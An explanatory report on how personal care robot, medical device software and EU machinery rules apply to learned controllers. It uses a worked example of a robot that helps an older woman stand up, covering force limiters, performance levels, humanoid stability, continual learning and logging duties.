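# How personal care robot and medical device standards treat learned controllers

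## Learned controllers and the rules that apply to them

A learned controller is software that chooses a machine's actions and acquired its behaviour from training data or trial and error. Most are neural networks, which calculate their outputs through many multiplications and additions, using up to many millions of numerical settings called parameters. A training program adjusts the parameters until the outputs score well on examples or in practice runs. Developers write the training program, but not the rules by which the finished network turns a camera image into a movement. Learned controllers are now built into robots that touch people and into medical devices, where a wrong movement or dose can injure someone.

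Four sets of rules apply most directly to these products. *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), known as ISO 13482, is the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for personal care robots. *Medical device software* (2006), or IEC 62304, is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for how manufacturers develop and maintain software for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes guidance for companies that want to sell medical devices in the United States. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets legal safety requirements for machines sold in the EU.

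All four use much the same method. The manufacturer states what the product is for, works out how it could hurt someone in that use, and gathers evidence that it has dealt with the dangers. This method is harder to apply to learned controllers because no document fully describes what they will do. It is harder still to apply to general-purpose AI agents, which pursue open-ended tasks by using software tools, because they have no single fixed use to start the analysis from.

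### A robot that helps someone stand up

A home robot might, for example, help an older woman stand up from her chair. It rolls up to her, she takes hold of a padded grip at the end of its arm, and the arm pulls her forward and up until she is standing. The arm is controlled by a neural network, which receives the camera image, the arm's joint angles and the force on the grip fifty times a second, and each time outputs a speed for each joint. The manufacturer trained the network on recordings of carers helping people up, then on simulated attempts in which a scoring rule rewarded smooth rises and penalised falls.

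If the manufacturer fixes the parameters before shipping the robot, the network is a frozen model, whose parameters change only if the manufacturer installs a new version. Under continual learning, the robot keeps changing its parameters in the woman's living room, perhaps pulling a little less each time she leans away from it. That may suit her better, but the network controlling the robot is no longer the one the manufacturer tested, and two robots that were identical when they left the factory become different.

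A frozen model can still adapt to some degree. If its input includes the last ten seconds of force readings, it can pull harder for a heavier person without any change to its parameters. The rule that maps inputs to outputs stays fixed, so a tester can run the same rule again next year.

### Four meanings of "non-deterministic"

People often call learned controllers non-deterministic. The word covers four different properties, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

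Random sampling can make a learned controller respond differently to the same input. Some networks output probabilities for several possible actions, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the robot may pull gently now and firmly a moment later. Randomness helps during training, when the robot has to try different actions, but in the finished product the manufacturer can switch it off and always take the most probable action. Small variations may still come from the hardware. Processors working in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, and because computers round after each addition, the totals may differ in their last digits. Manufacturers can usually prevent this too, although doing so slows the controller somewhat.

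Sensitivity to small input changes is another matter, and it has nothing to do with chance. Imagine a toy controller that sets the pull of the arm, f, in newtons, from the woman's forward lean, x, in degrees:

f(x) = 40 + 100 · max(0, x − 30) − 100 · max(0, x − 30.5)

The max(0, ·) terms are a standard building block of neural networks. The pull is 40 newtons up to 30 degrees of lean, rises steeply between 30 and 30.5 degrees, and stays at 90 newtons beyond that. The controller is deterministic because the same lean always gives the same pull. But an engineer who tested it at 10, 20 and 30 degrees would have measured 40 newtons each time, with no reason to expect 90 at 31. A camera error of half a degree can more than double the force on the woman's arms.

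The jump in the toy example is visible in its formula, but a real network may combine millions of such terms over thousands of inputs, too many for anyone to find its jumps by reading. Mathematical methods can prove limits on a network's output over a small region of inputs, but they require much more computation as networks grow. A frozen network can therefore be deterministic and still unpredictable, because in most situations the only practical way to learn what it will do is to run it.

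People also use the word for behaviour that nobody can specify in advance. For a conventional controller, somebody writes a requirement, such as "if the force on the grip passes 150 newtons, stop pulling", and a tester checks the program against it. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a woman who is ready to stand looks like, so the manufacturer trained a network instead. Testing every possible image is also impossible, because the number of different images that a greyscale camera with 640 by 480 pixels and 256 levels of brightness can produce has about 740,000 digits. The images also depend on what the robot has just done, because the arm moves the woman and she reacts to it. Test evidence for a learned controller therefore always comes from a sample, and its worth depends on how well the sample matches the homes where the robot will work.

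Lastly, the controller's response to a given input can change over time through continual learning, or overnight through a new version from the manufacturer. A frozen model can also go out of date because the woman grows weaker or buys a lower chair. Controls on updates deal with changes to the software, but only observation of the robot in use will reveal changes in the woman or her home.

A manufacturer may be right to call its controller deterministic because the model is frozen and sampling is off. Freezing the model prevents it from learning in the home, and turning off sampling removes random draws. The controller's output can still jump when its input changes slightly, and there is still no specification of how it should behave.

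### Hazards, risks and the order in which to reduce them

The Machinery Regulation defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". The arm's motor is a hazard because it can pull hard enough to hurt a shoulder. Harm is the injury itself. Risk combines how probable an injury is with how bad it would be, so a rare broken hip and a frequent bruise may both call for action. A safety function serves to remove or reduce a risk, and its failure could raise that risk. A separate circuit that cuts the pull whenever the grip force passes a limit performs a safety function. The network that steers the arm need not perform one, and whether it does has legal consequences in the EU.

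A safe state is a condition the system can enter in which it endangers no one. A factory robot can often reach one by stopping and switching off its power. For the home robot, the safe state depends on what the woman is doing. While she still sits firmly in her chair, the arm can stop and let go. Once she is halfway up and leaning on it, a limp arm would drop her, so the arm has to hold her or lower her slowly, which requires power, working motors and a controller.

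The manufacturer must first carry out a risk assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, it starts by determining the machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the home robot, the intended use might be limited to people who can bear part of their own weight and chairs above a certain height, and the foreseeable misuse might include treating the arm as a walking frame. The manufacturer then identifies the hazards, estimates the risks, decides which need reducing, and reduces them in a fixed order of priority.

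The manufacturer must first design the robot to eliminate the hazard or, if that is impossible, minimise the risk. Examples include a motor too weak to injure a shoulder and a padded forearm with no gap that could trap a finger. The manufacturer then adds protective measures against the remaining risks, such as a force limit on the grip. It may turn to information only after these two steps, telling users which risks are left and what training they need. ISO 13482 has the same three elements, which it calls inherently safe design, protective measures and information for use.

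Putting design first, then safeguards, then warnings matters more for a learned controller than for a conventional one. A weak motor limits the injury whatever the network commands, including commands that never appeared in testing. A force limit is nearly as effective if its sensor works and it is safe to stop pulling at that moment. A warning in the manual relies on a frail person to notice that the robot is about to make a mistake. But design can't remove all the risk, because an arm that helps an adult out of a chair has to support much of her weight, and an arm that strong can also hurt her.

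### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Much of machine safety engineering developed to deal with faults, in which a part does not do what its specification requires. A cable might break, a sensor might stick, a bit might flip in memory, or a programmer might type a plus for a minus. Engineers defend against faults effectively by duplicating components, having them check one another, and calculating how often dangerous hardware failures should occur.

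Now suppose the woman wears a dark dressing gown and sits in a dark armchair in the evening. The network misjudges where her body ends and the chair begins and wrongly detects that she is leaning forward, so the robot pulls too early. The camera delivers a correct image, the processor multiplies correctly, and the motors follow their commands. This is a functional insufficiency, a harmful output from a working system whose design or training does not cover the situation. The term comes from car safety, where the standard ISO 21448 deals with driver assistance that misreads the road.

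Defences against faults can fail completely against insufficiencies. For example, two processors can run the same network, with the arm stopping whenever their outputs disagree. If a bit flips in one processor, the outputs differ and the arm stops. But both processors compute the same wrong answer for the dark dressing gown, so the check does not stop the arm. Unlike worn cables, which develop in different robots at different times, this insufficiency is present from the first day in every robot with that version of the network.

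How often a misreading does damage depends on how often the situation comes up. If the network misreads the conditions one time in 2,000 that a person stands up, someone who gets up ten times a day will meet those conditions about every 200 days. The manufacturer cannot take that figure from a component's data sheet. It has to estimate it from the robot's intended use, including who will use the robot, in what rooms and at what hours.

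### How intended use decides which rules apply

Intended use also determines which rules the manufacturer must follow. If it sells the robot as a convenience for people who find low chairs a nuisance, the robot is a machine for personal care. ISO 13482 covers mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers, and this robot best fits the physical assistant category. The standard allows for physical contact between robot and person, but it excludes robots that are medical devices. In the EU, machinery law also applies.

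If the same manufacturer sells the same robot for patients recovering from a hip operation, it is selling a medical device, even if the arm and the network's parameters are identical. The FDA then regulates the robot in the United States, and the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, applies in the EU. IEC 62304 covers the software, because it applies both to software that is itself a medical device and to software embedded in one. It does not cover the validation and final release of the whole device, so it is not sufficient on its own.

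EU law counts compensation for a disability as a medical purpose, so a robot "for people who can no longer stand up unaided" may fall under medical device law even if its brochure never mentions patients. A manufacturer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about where ordinary frailty ends and disability begins. A medical device that is also a machine must still meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than the medical ones. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under EU low-voltage or radio equipment law. A robot that pulls a person to her feet is unlikely to count as a household appliance, but its manufacturer would have to establish whether it does.

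Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a French trade summary, also notes that the same humanoid robot may fall under different standards on a production line and as a service robot. It ties the rules to a robot's actual use. The legal test differs slightly, because the Machinery Regulation defines intended use by the information in the manufacturer's instructions. This gives the manufacturer considerable influence over its own obligations, but it must also consider foreseeable misuse. For example, a manufacturer whose manual says "not for leaning on" must still take into account that people who are unsteady on their feet will lean on the robot.

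### Where each instrument stands

The instruments differ in legal force. A law binds everyone who sells in its territory. A standard is voluntary, but it can have legal effect. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. FDA guidance is not binding, but it describes what the agency's reviewers expect to see from manufacturers.

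| Instrument | What it is | Who issues it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Voluntary standard, personal care robots | ISO | 2014 edition is the published one; second edition was in final approval and unpublished when last reported, in September |
| IEC 62304 | Voluntary standard, medical device software | IEC | 2006 edition with 2015 amendment is current; second edition still in drafting, expected 2028 or 2029 |
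| FDA guidance | Non-binding recommendations under US device law | FDA | In use; guidance on changes authorised in advance has been final since December 2024 |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Law | European Parliament and Council | Applies from 20 January 2027; Directive 2006/42/EC applies until then |
| Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745 | Law | European Parliament and Council | Has applied since May 2021 |

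The second edition of ISO 13482 is close to publication. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed the final draft, *Robotics*, as registered for formal approval. The draft widens the subject from personal care robots to service robots in private and commercial use, adds material on functional safety, and still excludes medical applications. Le Fil Robotique reported it as unpublished in September. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar advertisement from the testing company Intertek, already refers to an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026", but this is weak evidence that the standard has been published.

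The second edition of IEC 62304 is much further from publication. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device manufacturers, the 2025 committee draft received just under 1,500 comments, and in July 2026 the working group was preparing a second committee draft. IEC forecasts publication in October 2028, but the institute thinks 2029 is more realistic. An earlier attempt at a second edition was withdrawn around the turn of 2022. It would have extended the standard's scope to "health software", which includes software for the delivery of care. If the new edition's scope is as wide, it might cover the home robot's software even if that software has no medical purpose.

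The Machinery Regulation changed before it began to apply. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, the high-risk requirements in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, no longer apply directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, explains that the European Commission must instead write these requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and that the new provisions should apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer that puts the non-medical version of the home robot on the EU market in February 2027 will therefore have to comply with the Machinery Regulation about eighteen months before the AI provisions are due to apply.

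## Limits on speed, force and space in ISO 13482

ISO 13482 relies heavily on limits to a robot arm's speed, force and range of movement that are imposed by something other than its controller. These limits work the same way whether the commands come from a neural network, a hand-written program or a joystick, so a manufacturer can make the robot safer without understanding why its controller moves the arm as it does.

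The manufacturer can place a second, much simpler controller with its own force sensor between the home robot's network and its motors. This controller passes the network's commands on unchanged while the pull on the grip is below 150 newtons, and above that it blocks them and holds the arm where it is. An engineer can read its short program, work out how each part might fail, and test it at 149 and 151 newtons without knowing anything about the network.

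### The safety functions in clause 6

Clause 6 of ISO 13482:2014 covers safety functions for stopping, operational space, speed, sensing, stability and force. It also covers singularities. Near these arm positions, the usual control formulas can produce commands for extremely high joint speeds.

Speed and force limits prevent different injuries. If the arm swings into the woman's face, the damage depends largely on the arm's kinetic energy, which rises with the square of its speed. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 metres per second, but only 0.125 joules at 0.25 metres per second. A force limit helps little against a blow, which may be over before the motors can respond. The force limit matters once she is holding the grip, because the arm then moves slowly but could keep pulling hard for several seconds.

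Limits on space work through zones around the robot. The maximum space is everything its moving parts can sweep through, and the restricted space is the part of that space that limiting devices confine the robot to. The robot starts a safety function, such as slowing down, if a person enters the safeguarded space, and stops if the person enters the protective stop space. The zones may move with the robot and change with its shape, so a robot with its arm stretched out can keep a larger area clear than one with its arm folded.

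These zones protect a grandchild who runs past, but not the woman the robot is lifting, because she has to be inside all of them. The standard provides for this with "allowed contact", which means any touching that the manufacturer permits. Once she takes the grip, her safety depends on the robot's stability and the limits on its force and speed.

A limit is also independent of the controller only if its inputs are. The 2014 edition allows software limits, which are restrictions on space, speed or force inside the control system. If the software that enforces the stop zone gets the woman's position from the same network that steers the arm, a single misreading can make both fail. A force sensor in the grip, wired to its own processor, doesn't have this weakness.

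### Wrong decisions in the 2014 edition

The hazard identification clause in the 2014 edition requires manufacturers to give particular consideration to "uncertainty of autonomous decisions made by the robot" and the hazards that wrong decisions could cause. Manufacturers must also consider differences in users' physical condition, robot movements that are normal but unexpected, and people or animals that suddenly jump in front of the robot. The dark dressing gown that fools the home robot's camera belongs in this analysis, even though no part of the robot has failed.

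Clause 5.12, "Hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", requires that a wrong decision not create an unacceptable risk. A manufacturer can work toward this by making wrong decisions rarer or by limiting the damage they can do.

To show that a learned controller rarely makes wrong decisions, the manufacturer needs test results from a sample of homes, users and lighting conditions that resembles the real ones, whereas a reliable force limiter is enough to show that the robot can't pull harder than 150 newtons when the controller is wrong. Machine safety engineers have decades of experience with limiting force and a numerical scale for the result. They have no equivalent scale for how often a robot may misjudge whether someone is ready to stand.

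### What the second edition changes

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) is the draft that national standards bodies voted on that autumn. Its foreword lists the main changes from the 2014 edition. The committee reorganised the document, removed the clauses on person carriers, added clauses on cybersecurity and data protection and on robots that use lifts, and wrote a detailed clause on wearable robots. Machine learning is not on the list, and none of the standards that the draft cites as indispensable is about it.

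The old clause 5.12 became clause 4.12, "Autonomous decisions and actions". Its subclauses cover safe design, safeguards, information for users, and verification and validation, all in about one page of a draft of more than 120 pages. The new Annex C, on the performance that safety functions must achieve, takes up 17 pages. It is normative, meaning that a manufacturer has to follow it to claim conformity, whereas all five annexes to the 2014 edition were informative. Page counts are a crude measure, but most of the added detail on control concerns how reliably the limits work, and much less concerns the quality of the decisions they constrain.

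The final text may differ. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025, after the vote and comments. ISO's abstract for it doesn't mention machine learning either, but an abstract might not mention a few new sentences in clause 4.12. A manufacturer should check that clause when the edition appears.

ISO covers machine learning in machinery in a separate technical report, ISO/TR 22100-5. In it, ISO (2021) warned that the complexity of machine learning can compromise safety and described how to apply the general risk assessment process to machines that use it. Technical reports contain guidance and no requirements, so a manufacturer can conform to ISO 13482 without following this one.

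The reorganisation also affects the home robot. The 2014 edition divided physical assistant robots into two types, those fastened to the user and those the user can hold and release freely. The home robot is the second type, a restraint-free assistant, because the woman can let go of its grip. The draft covers assistive forces in detail only in its clause on wearable robots, so the manufacturer of a robot that people hold on to has to work from the general clauses on physical contact and force control.

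### How reliable a limit has to be

A force limiter can itself fail. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), known as ISO 13849-1, grades safety functions from performance level a, the least reliable, to level e. Each level corresponds to a range of hourly rates of dangerous failure, meaning failure that leaves the function unable to protect anyone.

The manufacturer must first determine which level it needs. In the 2024 draft of ISO 13482, this depends on how severe the injury could be, how probable the dangerous event is, and whether the person could avoid harm. ISO 13849-1 presents a general version of this method as a branching chart, in which the second of the three questions is how often people are exposed to the hazard. The results range from level a, for a slight injury, rare exposure and an easy escape, to level e, for a serious injury, frequent exposure and little chance of escape.

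For the home robot's force limiter, the injury could be serious, because too hard a pull might throw the woman forward and break her hip. She is exposed to this risk every time she stands up. The last question is whether she could avoid the injury. A fit person who felt the arm pull too hard would let go, so the limiter would need level d. The woman can't safely let go when she is halfway up and needs the arm for support, so for her it needs level e. This means the limiter must be about ten times as reliable for her as for the fit person, and the level that applies depends on how the manufacturer describes the intended user.

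Suppose the manufacturer sells 10,000 robots and each runs for two hours a day. Together they run for 10,000 × 2 × 365 = 7.3 million hours a year. Multiplying these hours by the failure rates gives the expected number of dangerous failures in the fleet each year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 73 to 730 |
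| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 22 to 73 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 7 to 22 |
| d | 1 in ten million to 1 in a million | 0.7 to 7 |
| e | Below 1 in ten million | Below 0.7 |

With a level d limiter, between 0.7 and 7 robots a year would lose their force limit. This would injure someone only if the network also commanded too strong a pull before anyone discovered the failure.

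Engineers estimate the rate for a real design from four properties of the hardware, which *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists as the degree of duplication, the average time before a part fails dangerously, the share of dangerous failures that self-checks detect, and protection against a single cause that disables both copies. Ding, Cui and colleagues, who work for Siemens, also give figures for one of the company's factory emergency stops. Its button contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety computer 5.0, and the two switches that cut the power 1.45. The total is about 7.4 per billion hours, well inside level e. A fleet of 10,000 home robots with a stop this reliable would have one dangerous failure in about 19 years.

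### Why the figure leaves out bad judgement

None of those inputs measures how good a decision is. If a network mistakes a dark armchair for a leaning person, the error does not come from wear, and a second copy of the network would make the same error.

The earlier example assumed that the home robot misreads conditions once in every 2,000 times a person stands up. If each of the 10,000 owners stands up ten times a day, the robots help people up 36.5 million times a year and misread the situation about 18,000 times. The level d limiter would still fail dangerously no more than about seven times. A manufacturer could correctly report only the limiter's figure and still tell a regulator very little about how often the robot pulls at the wrong moment.

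How much those 18,000 misreadings matter depends on how the limiter responds. If a misreading makes the network pull at 300 newtons, the limiter intervenes at 150 and nearly always works. But when the woman leaned half a degree further forward, the toy controller in the previous section jumped from 40 to 90 newtons, which is too little to trigger the limiter. That pull is safe for someone who is ready to rise, but it could tip over someone who has just shifted in her seat to reach for a cup.

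The manufacturer could lower the limit to 60 newtons, but then the robot might be unable to help heavier users. This is the main weakness of physical limits for a robot that has to push or pull people. A robot that delivers tea can have a very low force limit because it never needs to press on anyone. The same force from the home robot can help or harm, depending on its timing, its direction and the state of the person.

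### How much force a person can take

The 2014 edition sets no general numerical limit on force. It defines a safety-related force limit as the greatest force that a point on the robot can exert "without creating an unacceptable risk", so the manufacturer has to find the value. According to the scope clause, "no exhaustive and internationally recognized data" on impacts, such as pain or injury limits, existed when ISO published the standard. The standard does refer to studies of pain tolerance in adults and of collisions with various parts of the body. Its introduction says that future editions might include more complete figures for children, older people and pregnant women.

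Makers of industrial robots have had numerical limits for longer. *ISO/TS 15066*, a 2016 technical specification, set limits on force, pressure and speed for robots that share a workspace with people, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). ISO brought this material into its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. The limits are for workers, who are generally younger and steadier than the woman in the chair.

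A home robot manufacturer may still use them, but ISO 13482 requires it to validate that any numerical values it takes from another source for its risk estimate are appropriate. The standard has a similar warning about two general machinery standards, one on positioning safeguards and one on ergonomic design. Anyone who uses their figures must consider whether those figures suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

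A later technical report, ISO/TR 23482-1 (ISO, 2020), describes ways to test personal care robots against the safety requirements of ISO 13482. The manufacturer uses its own risk assessment to decide which tests it needs and with what parameters, and it may conclude that other tests are acceptable. A companion report, ISO/TR 23482-2, explains the requirements on close interaction and contact and helps designers with little experience of risk assessment.

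This flexibility is reasonable for a standard that covers products from tea trolleys to powered walking aids. It also means that two manufacturers of similar robots could test at different forces, on different parts of the body, and both conform. For the home robot, a collision test would show what happens when the arm bumps into a stationary person. A test of the lift itself would need people, or a mechanical substitute that reproduces well how people lean, hesitate and change their minds.

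### Lee's criticism of the revision

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that the second edition doesn't deal adequately with such behaviour. In a May 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, he describes interaction between people and robots as bidirectional, meaning that what the robot does changes what the person does, which changes what the robot senses and does next. For instance, the woman might stiffen when the arm starts to pull. The network might treat this as extra weight and pull harder, which would make her stiffen more, and every force in the sequence could still be below the limit.

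Lee accepts that ISO 13482 covers hazard identification and risk assessment, and that the related guidance recognises unpredictable behaviour and incorrect decisions. He objects that the standard contains no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement mechanisms for hazards that arise from the relationship between robot and person. He also objects to how people decide whose way of walking counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable. He argues that older people, often the main intended users, have no systematic representation in the working groups.

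Some of this is too strong as a description of the whole framework. The 2024 draft has a subclause on verifying autonomous decisions and a normative annex on safety functions, and ISO/TR 23482-1 supplies test methods. But the annex sets the performance of safety functions, and the manufacturer chooses its own tests. Lee appears to be right on the narrower point that no binding test establishes whether a robot responds safely to the full range of people it will meet.

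The gap is more serious for some robots than for others. Lee thinks that engineers can't solve the problem by narrowing the conditions of use, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home. That is persuasive for a humanoid meant to do any household chore. The maker of the standing-up robot, however, can narrow those conditions. It can require a chair of a certain height, exclude people who can't bear any of their own weight, and prevent the robot from starting when a child is nearby. The maker would still have to test with frail people, but it could specify which frail people and in what situation.

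### Robots that fall over without power

Most limits require a safe action for the robot to take when it reaches them, which for factory machines is usually stopping. The home robot's wheeled base stays upright without power, but the woman it is lifting may fall. A two-legged robot balances by constantly moving its joints, so it falls if a safety circuit cuts the power, even when it is not lifting anyone. It may land on the person the circuit was meant to protect.

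Ding and colleagues investigated how far existing methods apply to such a robot. They had a Unitree G1 humanoid pick up and put down small cubes in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. When someone broke the beam, a safety computer sent the robot a wireless command to stop and remain standing. Established methods can give a failure rate for the equipment up to that command, but not yet for what follows, because the stop depends on the robot's proprietary balancing software, which runs on a computer with no safety rating. The robot as a whole therefore has no performance level.

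The stop is also slow. The light curtain reacts in 11 milliseconds, but the robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to come to a stable stand. If one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step first, and it can fall if it halts too abruptly. In the worst case, stopping takes about 1.1 seconds in total. Safety engineers assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so the curtain would have to be at least 1.76 metres from the robot, which is more than the width of the work area. The required distance is even greater if the robot is walking towards the person. In a home, someone may already be holding the robot's hand, so safety cannot depend on keeping a minimum distance.

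Ding and colleagues also interrupted the wireless connection in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced stand within 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging but very weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still get through twelve stops without a fall about 7 per cent of the time.

The humanoid market is small but no longer experimental. Companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids for commercial and professional use in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation lists safety standards, cost and the lack of a strong business case among the obstacles to wider use.

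ISO is developing a safety standard for robots that need active control to stay upright, but only for industrial mobile robots. According to the proposal, ISO had no safety standard for these robots, published or in development. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025. The work has so far produced a committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which excludes robots in non-industrial environments and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for those.

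Two other ISO documents leave the same gap. *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft of common requirements for service and industrial robots, excludes both the service robots that ISO 13482 covers and the lifting of people. ISO 18646-5 describes how to measure the walking performance of legged service robots, but it is not meant for verifying safety requirements.

ISO 13482 therefore remains the main robot safety standard for a humanoid in a home. Its 2024 draft has clauses on mechanical stability and stability control. But in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, Prather ranks stability as the first safety concern with humanoids and finds that no current standard fully addresses the risks of dynamic balance. Until one does, each manufacturer has to decide in its own risk assessment what a humanoid should do if it starts to fall while someone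 is leaning on its arm.

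## Learned safety functions under EU machinery law

From 20 January 2027, a manufacturer that sells the non-medical home robot in the EU must meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on control systems. (The original 2023 text says 14 January, which the EU later corrected.) Some of these rules apply to every machine, and others only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the Regulation's undefined term for behaviour that machine learning produces or changes. If a self-evolving part performs a safety function, the manufacturer must have it assessed before sale by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to examine products.

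### Rules for control systems

The main rules are in section 1.2.1 of Annex III, which contains the Regulation's essential health and safety requirements. For every machine, the manufacturer must ensure that neither a hardware fault nor an error in the control logic leads to a hazardous situation, and must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.

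Three further requirements apply to machines that have self-evolving behaviour and can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", it must record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The ban on hazardous changes applies to all machines, so it binds the home robot's manufacturer whatever "self-evolving" turns out to mean. The rule about errors in the control logic also applies to all machines, but it is unclear whether it covers cases where the network runs as trained and still mistakes, for example, a dark dressing gown for a person leaning forward. If it does, the manufacturer needs something else to catch every dangerous misreading, as the force limiter does for pulls above 150 newtons. Under Annex III, a manufacturer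 that cannot meet every objective with current technology must come as close as it can.

### Learning in the home

The Regulation does not ban continual learning. Suppose the robot learns a single number for each user, between 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies the network's output force by it. When the network outputs 100 newtons, the arm pulls with between 80 and 120 newtons. The manufacturer can test the robot at both ends of this range and at several points in between, and the separate limiter still intervenes at 150 newtons. The manufacturer can then argue fairly confidently that this learning cannot create a new hazard.

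If the robot can change all of the network's parameters, the manufacturer can't make the same argument. The network might become any of a practically unlimited number of different controllers, and tests on the factory version provide little evidence about the others. Such a robot could comply only if something outside the network kept every possible version safe.

The ban also covers changes people make. Under the Regulation, anyone who operates or adjusts a machine is an operator, so the manufacturer may not give the woman's daughter an app that raises the force limit to 200 newtons.

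The manufacturer must also consider learning before the sale. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which accompanied the original proposal, raised the concern that manufacturers might not be able to fully assess the risks of machine learning before a product reached the market. The final law requires them to assess hazards that are foreseeable at that point as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. For example, the woman might lean away from the arm for a week because her shoulder is sore. The robot's number then falls to 0.8, and the arm pulls too weakly to finish the lift, so she drops back into her chair. The robot has learned as its designers intended, and the manufacturer should have foreseen the result.

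This duty does not cover unforeseen changes. The law handles those through its ban on hazardous changes and the concept of "substantial modification", under which some unplanned changes after sale require a new assessment.

### Task, space and correction

The standing-up robot has a fairly clear task and movement space. It helps one person rise from a suitable chair, and it moves between the chair and its charging point. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, doubts that the rule will be as easy to apply to other robots, because users often decide which tasks a robot performs and where, and they change their minds. A software update or a new robotic hand may also expand what the robot can do. He expects technical standards to specify how the limits can adapt.

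A manufacturer could respond by defining the task very broadly, perhaps as "help in the home". The robot would then rarely leave its defined task, but the definition would barely restrict it. The risk assessment would also become much harder, because it has to cover the whole intended use.

The duty to allow correction at all times means that someone may stop the robot when a woman it is helping to stand is only halfway out of her chair, and halting there could make her fall. The Regulation requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, to trigger or permit protective movements. The robot can therefore lower her into the chair when someone presses the button. A power failure must not create a hazardous situation either, so the arm needs a reserve battery or a brake that lets it sink slowly.

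The ergonomics rules in Annex III are closer to Lee's concern about how robots and people affect each other. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond to people "adequately and appropriately" and explain to operators what it is going to do and why. For example, the home robot could announce the lift and wait for an answer. However, like the clauses Lee criticised in ISO 13482, the Regulation contains no test for whether a response is adequate.

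### What the robot has to record

The Regulation requires all machines to keep a log of interventions in their software, and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines must also keep data on the decision-making of their software-based safety systems for one year after collecting it. Both records are kept only to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request.

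The one-year rule does not specify how much detail the data must contain, and the storage needed depends on that detail. The home robot runs two hours a day and makes 50 decisions a second. If it stores 20 four-byte numbers for each decision, such as joint angles, forces and commands, a year of data takes about 10 gigabytes. If it also stores an uncompressed 640 by 480 greyscale camera image for each decision, the total rises to about 40 terabytes. However, an investigator would need the image to find out that a dark dressing gown had caused the network's error.

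The rule also covers only safety systems. If the network performs no safety function, the manufacturer has to record the decisions of the force limiter (assuming it runs on software) but not those of the network. An ill-timed pull of 90 newtons could tip the woman over without triggering the limiter, and the compulsory record might contain nothing useful about her fall. A careful manufacturer would record more than the law requires, as far as data protection law allows.

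### When a notified body must assess the product

Manufacturers of most machines assess their own products and then apply the CE mark, which declares that the product meets EU requirements. Annex I lists the exceptions. For products in Part B, the manufacturer may still assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. For products in Part A, the manufacturer must always involve a notified body.

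Item 5 of Part A covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions. Safety components are, by definition, sold separately. Item 6 covers machines with such systems built in. If a notified body has already assessed a component under item 5, installing it in a machine does not by itself require a second assessment.

A learned controller that works behind conventional safety functions falls under neither item, however complex it is. Whether the home robot's controller fits this description depends on the robot's risk assessment. The force limiter can't prevent a moderate pull at the wrong moment. If the manufacturer relies on the network to recognise when the woman is ready and counts this as protection against a fall, the network performs a safety function.

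The manufacturer could instead put a button in the grip that the woman must hold down throughout the lift. A simple circuit would then allow the arm to pull only while the button is pressed, and the network would control only how it pulls. This probably keeps the network out of item 6, but people who lose their balance tend to grip harder instead of letting go of the button.

The law thus gives manufacturers a good reason to keep learned software out of safety functions. It also gives them an incentive to describe that software as a convenience feature when someone's safety depends on it. A market surveillance authority could challenge that description, but probably only after the robot was on sale.

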